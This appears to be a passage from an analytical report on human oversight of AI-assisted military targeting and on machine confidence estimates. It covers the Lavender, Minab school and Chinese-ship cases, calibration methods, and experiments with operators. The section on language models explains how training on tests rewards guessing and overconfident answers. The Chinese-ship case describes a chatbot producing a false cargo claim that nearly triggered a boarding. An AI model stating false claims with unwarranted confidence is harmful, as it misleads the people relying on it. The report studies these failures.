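The evidence here is unusually good because engineers can use flight data to work out whether the aircraft would have hit the ground, and so count the system's successes, failures and unnecessary interventions. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a similar case on aircraft carriers. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does better and manual corrections make crashes more likely.

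The Navy and Air Force in effect order their pilots to rely on a machine, much as the Army did with Patriot. But they had good evidence about the task their pilots faced, while the Army took a level of trust that suited one kind of attack and applied it in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

### Reports of rapid approvals in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published accounts by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a system they said rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was male. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the report as saying that people acted as a "rubber stamp" although the system was wrong up to 10 per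 cent of the time.

The Israeli military disputed this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. There is no public record of the approvals that would settle the matter.

If the officers' account is accurate, an error rate of 10 per cent would mean up to 3,700 wrongly marked people. A 20-second check of the target's sex would catch some of those errors, but not those in which a man shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. The officers also said that the army knew the error rate from checking a sample and went ahead anyway.

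The main cause would therefore be command policy. Commanders had set the standard for approval and left too little time for a real check, so even an officer with well-calibrated trust in the system could have approved the same people as targets. The reports don't conflict with the experiment in which Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes based on AI, because participants in that experiment could follow their own judgement.

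### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States made heavy use of AI-supported planning in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven ran Anthropic's language model Claude and helped generate and prioritise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

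One of them was an elementary school in the town of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials, some of whom took part in the investigation. Their information is valuable, but they may have reasons to stress some causes over others.

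The targeting data were wrong before any software processed them. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff fed that entry into Maven along with other potential targets.

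This kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military agency and their databases still placed the embassy at its old address.

Nobody outside the investigation can yet say what Maven contributed to the Minab strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. The Los Angeles Times reports only that the site "emerged" as a recommended first-day target after staff had entered it. Gupta reports that a former senior defence official warned against assuming that Maven nominated the school, since the site had probably been on target lists for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes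 that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

The best evidence of over-reliance is the officials' account that some Central Command staff thought Maven would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound, which would make this an omission error like those of Skitka's students. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because software can do what its contract requires while its users believe it does more.

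Even this evidence is incomplete. The officials could not explain why staff had that expectation, and their published account does not establish that the people who held it handled the Minab entry. A reviewer working without AI might also have accepted the official record. Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій* quotes, in Ukrainian, a Pentagon official involved in the inquiry who said that they had been confident in their intelligence and that Minab had shown the danger of being too confident. This remark applies to trust in a database as much as to trust in a machine.

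Command policy removed other chances to catch the error. The officials said the order for an overwhelming first strike had left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven had reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, leaving Central Command's team with one person instead of ten. No one from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and one might not have exposed the mistake.

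Faster targeting can produce more wrong strikes even if people check each target as carefully as before. If one database entry in 200 were wrong and reviewers caught half of the errors, a list of 100 targets would lead to a wrong strike in about one operation in four, and a list of 1,000 would lead to two or three in every operation. These rates are invented, because the Pentagon has not said how many entries its staff removed before the attack. Without that number, it is impossible to tell from the Minab strike whether the reviewers were careless or caught many errors and missed a terrible one.

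More thought about the consequences would not have helped either if nobody questioned the entry. Summers notes that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. At Minab, both advisers would have been assessing a strike on a naval headquarters that wasn't there.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new checks had caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how many false alarms and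 misses there were.

The new feature should help, but because Maven now warns staff about some targets, they have more reason to take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

IBTimes UK reported on 16 October that the Pentagon planned to hold its report on the strike until after the midterm elections (*Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike*, 2026). United Nations investigators have found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The US has not publicly accepted responsibility.

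### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, but officials caught the mistake in time. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

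Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

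Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found the error. They then learned that an analyst had produced it with an AI chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. The public accounts don't explain what prompted the closer look or which evidence revealed the mistake. This matters because a routine check before every boarding would catch later errors too, whereas one officer's hunch might not.

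Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The label may fit the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without adequate checking, though we don't know what checks the analyst made. It fits the officers who planned the boarding less well. They had a document in a familiar format and apparently did not know a machine had produced its central claim. They were trusting the intelligence service, and training in how to judge AI would not have helped them if they did not know they were using it.

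The second use of AI may therefore have done as much harm as the first. Readers are likely to have some doubt about a chatbot's answer on a screen, but a properly formatted report has the authority of an institution. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and is a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to explain the uncertainty behind their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

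Bad data probably played a smaller part than at Minab, since the reported fault lay in the interpretation of the manifest. Fear of missing a nuclear shipment during a war presumably added urgency. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also contributed by ordering the rapid spread of AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. Intelligence experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* say the government has no single standard for verifying what those tools produce.

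People stopped the operation, but one episode can't show how often human oversight catches false reports. A false report about something less alarming than a nuclear shipment might never have received a second look, and nobody would have known that it was false.

### Human approval as a safeguard

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI. They were concerned that targeting could move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both can be true, because a person can make every final decision and still have no way to notice a wrong one.

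The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does little about this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it covers weapons that select or engage targets, but not software that recommends targets to a person. They want the Pentagon to name an individual accountable for each engagement that uses such software, and to require people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage.

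Whether reviewers can check targets properly depends on staffing as well as speed. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take one reviewer about 167 hours, or ten reviewers about 17 hours each. Planners can do much of this work before a war starts, so the pressure at Minab resulted partly from choices about when to attack and how many people to keep.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend keeping logs that auditors can inspect. To show how well people checked the software, the logs would have to include the targets people rejected, their reasons, and what turned out to be at each site.

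## How a machine estimates and reports its own uncertainty

Reviewers who have 1,000 targets to approve but time to examine only 100 could use a confidence report on each target to help them choose which 100. The report may be a percentage, a word such as "likely" or a coloured light, but its usefulness depends on how the machine calculates it. Image classifiers, robots and chatbots produce these estimates in different ways.

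### A classifier's score

An image classifier that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile computes a raw score for each label. A standard formula called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If the raw score is 3 for hostile and 1 for friendly, the formula gives 0.88 for hostile, and the display may show "hostile, 88 per cent". But the formula only measures how far apart the raw scores are, and it does not guarantee that 88 per cent of such labels are right.

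The number is often too high because of how developers train classifiers. Training pushes the number for the correct label towards 1 on a set of pictures with known answers. A large classifier may soon label nearly all of these pictures correctly, but more training can still reduce the measured error by pushing the raw scores further apart. The numbers then become more extreme although the classifier gets no better at labelling new pictures. When it mislabels a new picture, the number may be close to 1.

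Developers can correct much of this with held-out data, meaning pictures with known answers that they kept out of training. In a simple method called temperature scaling, they divide all the raw scores by one number, chosen so that the percentages fit the held-out results as closely as possible. In the example, dividing by 2 turns the scores of 3 and 1 into 1.5 and 0.5, which lowers the percentage from 88 to 73. The label doesn't change, because hostile still has the higher score.

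### Calibration and discrimination

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) defines calibration as the accuracy of a system's uncertainty estimates. A common measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group cases by reported confidence and, for each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of cases the system got right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

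Suppose a system makes 100 identifications. It reports a confidence of 0.9 for 50 of them, of which 40 are right, and 0.6 for the other 50, of which 30 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.05. Another system also gets 70 of the 100 right but reports 0.7 every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the operator choose which cases to check.

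The constant system lacks discrimination, which is how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. One measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| System | Reports | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
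|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 for 50 cases, 0.6 for 50 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| After correction | 0.8 for 50 cases, 0.6 for 50 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 |
| Constant | 0.7 for all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reported confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it. The original system has a better Brier score than the constant one, despite its calibration error.

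An operator with time to check 50 cases would choose those reported at 0.6 and find 20 of the 30 mistakes. With the constant system, the operator would have to choose at random and would find about 15. The gain is modest, and correcting the reported numbers doesn't increase it, because the same cases still rank lowest.

Correcting confidence scores matters more when people act on a threshold. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, a score above 80 per cent was a recommendation to attack. The original system's reports of 90 per cent would exceed that threshold, although only 80 per cent of them are right. Once corrected to 80 per cent, they would no longer exceed it.

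A low calibration error can also hide large errors in particular conditions. Suppose a system reports 0.8 confidence for each of 40 aircraft and identifies 32 correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. It could have identified 19 of 20 correctly in clear conditions but only 13 of 20 under heavy jamming, in which case its reported confidence was too low in clear conditions and too high under jamming. Combining calibration with other measures can hide more. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* averages calibration with four other properties into one reliability score, so a badly calibrated system could still score well overall.

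Units may also have too few results to detect miscalibration. If a system reports 0.9 confidence ten times and is right eight times, it may well be calibrated, since a calibrated system would get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time. A calibrated system would get 40 or fewer right out of 50 only about 2 per cent of the time.

### Simulating a robot's task before it starts

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a way for a robot to estimate its chances of success when the result of its actions depends partly on events it can't control. In the paper's example, a driverless truck has to deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it, and a supervisor who doesn't understand the truck's software has to decide whether to send it. A supervisor would face much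 the same problem with a supply convoy trying to avoid an ambush.

The most developed part of the framework is outcome assessment, which works as follows:

1. Designers give the software a model of the task. It contains the possible positions of the truck and the gang, the moves the truck can make, the probability of each result and a number of points for it. In the example, the truck gains 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and loses 100 for each time step on the road.
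2. The software uses the model to work out a plan, which specifies what the truck should do in every situation it might meet.
3. The supervisor or designer sets a standard, which is the lowest acceptable total. A standard of zero means that the truck has to arrive within about ten steps without being caught.
4. The software simulates the trip many times, 10,000 in one example, and records the total for each run.
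5. It calculates the average amount by which the runs beat the standard, counting runs that fell short as zero, and the average shortfall in the same way.
6. It subtracts the average shortfall from the average gain and divides by their sum. The result lies between −1, when every run falls short, and 1, when every run beats the standard.

The supervisor gets the result before the truck leaves. On one map, the gang caught the simulated truck slightly more often than the truck reached its destination, and the score was below zero. The truck was already following the best possible plan under the model, so the low score reflected a hard task rather than poor software.

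The score is easy to misread as a probability of success. If half of the runs beat the standard by 25 points and half miss it by 5, the average gain across all runs is 12.5 and the average shortfall is 2.5. The score is their difference divided by their sum, 10/15, or 0.67, even though the robot misses the standard in half of the runs.

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that two different missions can also get the same score. Suppose one mission has a 96 per cent chance of beating the standard by 1 point and a 4 per cent chance of missing it by 8. Another has a 20 per cent chance of beating it by 12 points and an 80 per cent chance of missing it by 1. Both score 0.5, but commanders are unlikely to regard them as equally safe.

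For tasks that either succeed or fail, researchers can use a version of the score that ignores the size of gains and losses. This version is the probability of success minus the probability of failure, on the same scale. A 90 per cent chance of success becomes 0.8, which a user could again mistake for 80 per cent.

A fuller display might prevent some of these mistakes. In *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, McGinley and Ahmed proposed a display for a lunar rover that shows the full spread of simulated results and marks several possible standards on it. A supervisor with time to look could then see the long tail of bad outcomes that a single number hides. Researchers have also tested whether simpler reports helped people supervising the delivery truck make better decisions.

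Outcome assessment assumes the robot has a good plan, but a small onboard computer may not find one in time. A factor called solver quality therefore compares the robot's planner with a stronger one that is too slow to run on the robot. Israelsen and colleagues ran the stronger planner on 341 random road networks and trained neural networks to predict how well it would do on others. A score of 1 means the robot's planner does about as well as the stronger one, and a score near 0 means it does much worse.

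A planner that works well on one map may fail on another. On a network of 13 junctions, planners that looked at least six steps ahead did about as well as the trusted one. On a network of 45 junctions, planners that looked seven or ten steps ahead scored about 0.4. A planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, possibly because the others detected enough danger that they loitered, which lost them points.

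Supervisors need both scores to know how to respond to a bad one. In one case, every simulated trip ended below zero because the planner had not finished its calculations, and outcome assessment gave −1. That forecast was correct for that plan, but the map was not the cause. A supervisor who saw only the outcome score might cancel a trip that needed a few more minutes of planning.

The framework has three other factors. Model validity covers whether the software's model of the task matches the real world, which designers could check against records of earlier trips. Alignment with the user's intent covers whether the software has turned the supervisor's instructions into the right goals. Past experience covers what the robot's own record, or that of similar robots, implies about the new task. Israelsen and colleagues have worked out full methods only for outcome assessment and solver quality.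 The gap is serious because the simulated results mean little if the model is wrong or the robot is pursuing the wrong goal.

Software can also repeat the assessment during a task. If the truck's sensors show the gang moving in ways that are very unlikely under the model, the software can run a new set of simulations. This uses less computing power than constant updates, but the new simulations help only if the model can represent what has changed.

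### DARPA's competency programme

In *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), DARPA announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme, which funded research on machines that estimate their own competence. Programme manager Jiangying Zhou gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell a person from an object with 90 per cent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other has 99 per cent accuracy but has done it fewer than 100 times.

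A short record may reflect luck. A car that succeeds only 90 per cent of the time has about a one in eight chance of a perfect record after 20 attempts. But if the second car in Zhou's example had succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, the passenger should still choose it, because that record suggests a true rate of about 95 per cent or more, while 900 successes in 1,000 suggest a rate between about 88 and 92 per cent.

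According to StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, which reproduces much of the call for proposals, DARPA wanted systems that record the conditions they encounter and summarise their own behaviour as rules, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". The systems would then combine the two into statements of their expected performance. In a final stage, DARPA planned to demonstrate the technology on military platforms. It awarded contracts worth $20.9 million in total to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems for four years of work.

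BAE Systems delivered the first version of its MindfuL software in July 2020. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*, BAE built MindfuL with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and this version could detect when a system had entered an environment it had not been trained for. Defence Online gives an example of the statements MindfuL is intended to produce, in which a system has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80 per cent accuracy, and the statement ends "manual override recommended".

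A statement like this comes from a track record, whereas outcome assessment relies on simulation. Zhou compared the method to human memory, telling Aviation Today (2020) that people remember when they did a task well or badly and connect this with the conditions at the time. A track record needs no model of the enemy or the terrain, but it does need enough attempts in each set of conditions, and the number per set falls quickly as conditions are added. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, so 1,000 attempts would average about 31 per combination.

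*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022) reports BAE Systems' results from the programme's second year. The software scored above 95 per cent for coverage, which is its ability to identify the conditions that affect performance. It correctly predicted the system's strategy in 90 per cent of trials. It scored 100 per cent when predicting how often the system would use each strategy, a measure that allowed for the system behaving differently in the same conditions.

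The software scored 80 per cent for fidelity, and only for a high-level summary covering a few combinations of conditions. Fidelity matters most to an operator, because in CAML it meant whether the software predicted the level of competence accurately. The 80 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how wrong the other predictions were. Reporting 90 per cent when the truth is 85 does little harm, but reporting 90 when the truth is 50 could be disastrous. These scores are also the developer's own.

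CAML also funded work on outcome assessment. Draper, an engineering laboratory, described a study with the University of Colorado Boulder in which a simulated surveillance drone had to collect data from a radio tower without an adversary detecting it. The drone's software learned a model of how such missions unfold and used it to forecast the result before take-off, accounting for battery life and weather. Learning the model avoids writing it by hand, but the forecast then depends on the missions in the training data.

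In its CAML programme, DARPA set out to judge whether the machine's statements were accurate, not how people perceived them, according to the call for proposals in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*. Testing accuracy first was sensible, because a clear display of bad estimates would help nobody. But even a perfect result in CAML would not show that operators made better decisions. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

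### Confidence from language models

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If an analyst asks it to label a ship "military" or "civilian", developers can read the probability of each word and treat it much like a classifier's score. This works less well for longer answers, because the model divides the probability among different ways of saying the same thing. It may give a low probability to each sentence about a ship's cargo even when nearly all the likely sentences name the same cargo.

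Users can also ask the model how confident it is. It generates its answer, such as "90 per cent" or "almost certain", in the same way as the rest of its text. Unless developers have trained it to match its stated confidence to its accuracy, the answer may reflect how people usually write about confidence more than how often the model is right.

Training can also lead a model to overstate its confidence. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore tends to produce one that guesses. People who rate answers during training may also prefer those that sound sure.

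Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten name the same cargo, the software reports 90 per cent. This can expose answers the model has more or less made up, since those often change from one attempt to the next. It fails when the model has learned something false or is working from a misleading document, because it may give the same wrong answer every time. Asking ten times also takes more computing power than asking once, and may take more time than an operator has.

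Developers can test and correct any of these numbers on held-out questions, as they would with a classifier, but the range of questions is much wider. A model whose percentages match its accuracy on general-knowledge questions may be far off when an analyst asks about a cargo manifest. A new version of the model may also need a new correction.

A confidence report also has to reach the person who makes the decision. In the Chinese ship case, even if the chatbot had correctly reported low confidence in its claim, this would have helped the officers planning the boarding only if the analyst had kept it in the intelligence report.

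### Errors that the machine can't detect

The main weakness of all these methods is that the estimate often comes from the same model, or the same data, as the answer. If the model is wrong in a way its developers didn't anticipate, the estimate may be wrong too. This is most likely in unfamiliar conditions, when the operator most needs a warning.

Suppose a classifier trained on two types of aircraft is shown a new kind of drone. It has to divide 100 per cent between the two types because it has no "neither" option. If the drone's shape produces raw scores of 6 and 1, the classifier will report 99 per cent confidence in the first type. Dividing the scores by 2, a correction that worked on familiar aircraft, reduces this only to 92 per cent.

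A separate check for unfamiliar conditions, like the one in the first version of MindfuL, can help, but it depends on which features the designers chose to compare. If they recorded light and weather but not jamming, the software could treat a jammed radar picture on a clear day as familiar and report an excellent track record for it. Israelsen and colleagues accept that an agent can "only detect whatever it is designed to look for".

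Simulation has the same problem. If the truck's software simulates 10,000 trips and the truck succeeds in 90 per cent of them, the margin of error from chance is about 0.6 percentage points. That margin doesn't measure how closely the simulated gang's behaviour matches the real one's. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, high fuel prices lead the gang to wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape. If the model leaves this out, the reported success rate would stay near 90 per cent even if the true rate had fallen to 50 per cent, and running a million simulations would only make the wrong figure more precise. Military opponents have a strong reason to change their behaviour in ways the model leaves out, particularly once they learn what it includes.

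A supervisor can use some factors in the framework to check others. A low score for model validity, for example, should cast doubt on a high outcome score. Israelsen and colleagues note that these checks are limited because most of the data come from the agent's own model of the task. They recommend comparing forecasts with actual results, for instance with the Brier score. Researchers have also calculated Brier scores from simulated results, but a good score would not reveal mistaken assumptions shared by the forecast and the simulation.

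Even an accurate estimate may account for only some of the possible errors. The framework evaluates how the robot makes decisions and assumes that its sensor data are accurate. Similarly, a targeting tool could correctly report 95 per cent confidence that a building matches its database entry when that entry is years out of date. At Minab, such a report would have made the target look more certain.

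## Whether confidence reports improve operators' decisions

A confidence report can improve a decision only if it changes what the operator does. Take a perfectly calibrated system that reports 80 per cent confidence for half of its aircraft identifications and 60 per cent for the other half. Following every label gives 70 correct identifications out of 100. An operator who can identify 70 per cent of aircraft unaided would do better to follow the 80 per cent labels and decide the other 50 cases alone, which gives 75. But an operator who gets only 55 per cent right unaided should follow every label, so the confidence report is of no use to that person. (This assumes that operators find the machine's hard cases no harder than its easy ones.)

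Ideally, an experiment on confidence reports would tell the comparison group how often the system is right on average, because armed forces can give operators this figure at almost no cost, and operators can use it to decide whether to follow the system by default. Compared with that group, operators who receive confidence reports might give higher trust ratings, match their reliance more closely to the machine's competence, or achieve better outcomes, such as fewer crashes. Better-matched reliance often improves outcomes, but not if the operator who takes over does no better than the machine.

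### Pilots flying in ice

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the experiment that comes closest to this standard. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural network decision aid that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence in its own performance.

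Ice can make either the wing or the tail stall, and the two need opposite corrections, so a wrong response can be dangerous. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but a tail stall may require pulling back on the controls. A pilot who starts the wrong recovery has to notice quickly and reverse it.

The pilots who saw updated confidence information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence of better task outcomes, because the participants were professional pilots and the comparison group already knew the aid's average reliability. The study's abstract does not give the size of the difference, though, and any estimate from 15 pilots per group would be rough.

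The reversals suggest that confidence information can help after a decision as well as before it. A pilot who knows that the aid was unsure may treat the first recovery attempt as provisional and watch more carefully for signs that it is failing. This benefit would also apply to a battle manager who can redirect an aircraft, but much less to an air defence crew, which usually can't take back a shot.

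Confidence displays don't always help. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, a Clemson University dissertation, Price (2012) tested several of them on people using software to choose a prescription drug plan. Neither trust nor performance differed between the displays and a control condition with no display. Price doubted whether people had used the confidence information at all, and suggested that they might have gone by the software's reliability instead. They received feedback after every choice, which could have taught them roughly how reliable it was.

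Price also distinguishes tasks in which people lack information from tasks in which they lack the attention to process it, such as comparing many drug plans on many features. Adding information doesn't help much with the second kind. The icing pilots may have lacked information, because they couldn't easily tell how far to trust the aid's diagnosis. An officer reviewing hundreds of targets may instead lack attention, unless the confidence report reduces the number of cases that need it. Price recommends testing any confidence display against a control group before deploying it, since accurate confidence information is hard to produce and may have no effect.

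### Telling friend from foe

Some combat identification aids use a device on a soldier's rifle to send a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target is unknown, and may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. The chance that an unknown target is a friend therefore depends on how often the equipment fails. Suppose 50 of 100 people are friendly. If 90 per cent of the transponders work, 55 people will come up as unknown, and 5 of them (9 per cent) will be friends. If only 60 per cent work, 70 will come up as unknown, and 20 of them (29 per cent) will be friends. The soldier gets the same "unknown" result in both cases.

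*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) examines how people use automated combat identification aids. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a report on a Canadian defence research project, summarises three experiments on how an aid's reliability affects trust and reliance. Participants' trust was not necessarily well calibrated, but it guided their use of the aid, so a mistaken idea of its reliability could affect whom they shot at.

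The third experiment compared ways to display the aid's reliability. People became better at telling friend from foe when a graphic on the display degraded to show lower reliability. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the reliability information with the identification than when it showed them separately. The results suggest that soldiers can use reliability information to make better decisions, but comparing display formats doesn't show how much they gain over having no such information. Bryant describes the project's experiments as preliminary.

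*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a more realistic test, which varied the reliability of an identification aid. Twelve military police soldiers fired M16 rifles in live-fire scenarios while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. The aid was right either all of the time or 60 per cent of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects. The results show that reliability matters to trained soldiers under time pressure, but the experiment did not test whether a confidence report for each case would have helped them cope with the less reliable aid.

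*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) tested case-by-case confidence reports, but on 41 students. The students looked for a hidden enemy target in simulated radar images shown for one second each. An aid then gave its advice and reported 75, 50 or 25 per cent confidence that a target was present. These percentages were accurate, so a target was present in three quarters of the images with a 75 per cent report. On some trials the students had no aid. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right.

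With clear images, students reported a target about 77 per cent of the time when the aid was 75 per cent confident, 52 per cent of the time when it was 50 per cent confident, and 34 per cent of the time when it was 25 per cent confident. Spain and Bliss took this as evidence that confidence information can improve calibration. But they also found that students' false alarms increased with the aid's confidence, and they compared this to automation bias. When clear images had no target, students wrongly reported one 63 per cent of the time if the aid was 75 per cent confident, compared with 36 per cent of the time with no aid.

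Neither conclusion is quite right. Spain and Bliss don't report how often the students were right overall, but their other figures allow an estimate.

| Report (clear images) | Students' correct answers (estimate) | Correct answers from obeying the report |
|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent | 70% | 75%, by always answering "target" |
| 50 per cent | 62% | 50%, since the report gives no guidance |
| 25 per cent | 70% | 75%, by always answering "no target" |

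Students got more answers right when the report was informative than when it was not, so it probably helped them. But they would have done better still by relying on it more. Always answering "target" after a 75 per cent report would have raised a false alarm on every empty image, but it would also have produced more correct answers, so a rise in false alarms is not in itself a sign of bias. The rough match between the students' answers and the reported percentages is not a sign of good judgement either. As in the friend-or-foe example, matching a system's accuracy helps only people who can tell which cases to reject, and the students had little ability to do this after a one-second look.

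The calculation would change if a false alarm meant shooting at a civilian. An operator might then be right to hold fire after a 75 per cent report, and so would answer "no target" more often than the students did. A confidence report gives the probability of a target, but the operator or the commander still has to decide how high it must be to justify firing.

Spain and Bliss also told some students that the aid was an advanced "expert" system and others that it was obsolete, though it was equally accurate for both groups. When the images were poor and the aid gave a 75 per cent report, students with the "expert" aid reported a target 85 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the others.

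### Forecasts from a robot

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether people manage a robot better when they see its forecast of its own success. The 155 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had to get a simulated ground vehicle across a map that showed only its immediate surroundings and the areas it had explored. Driving into a crater ended the mission, and debris pushed the vehicle off course if it was driving itself. Participants could switch between driving by hand and letting the robot drive at any time, or abort the mission.

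On some trips, a sentence above the map gave the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, based on simulations of the trip, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". On other trips there was no forecast. Some participants received random forecasts, and some had a robot that made half of its moves at random.

Participants had significantly fewer failures with genuine forecasts than with none. The paper reports a moderate effect, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). But applying the usual formula to its reported test result and number of trips gives about 0.15, which is a small effect. Having a robot that drove well made more difference, with an effect of 0.35. Buyers with limited money may gain more from a robot that drives better than from one that forecasts its own performance better.

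Aborted missions also increased when the robot gave a forecast, so part of the drop in failures may have come from people calling off trips. Aborting a hopeless trip is often a good decision because it saves the robot. But a commander waiting for supplies would also want to know whether more trips reached their goal, which a drop in failures alone doesn't show.

Participants clearly responded to the forecasts, driving more by hand after "bad" and "very bad" ones and leaving more of the driving to the robot after better ones. Whether this was sensible depends on the stakes. Each participant started a trip with five bonus points, and lost all five for a failure, three for aborting and a tenth of a point for each move by hand. The map was 31 squares wide, so driving the whole way by hand would use up about three points. Assuming the person drove safely, letting the robot drive would earn more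 on average if its chance of success was above about 40 per cent. A participant could therefore reasonably leave the robot in charge after a "fair" forecast, which meant roughly even odds. If losing the robot cost a hundred times as much as an hour of a soldier's time, the same forecast should lead a soldier to take over.

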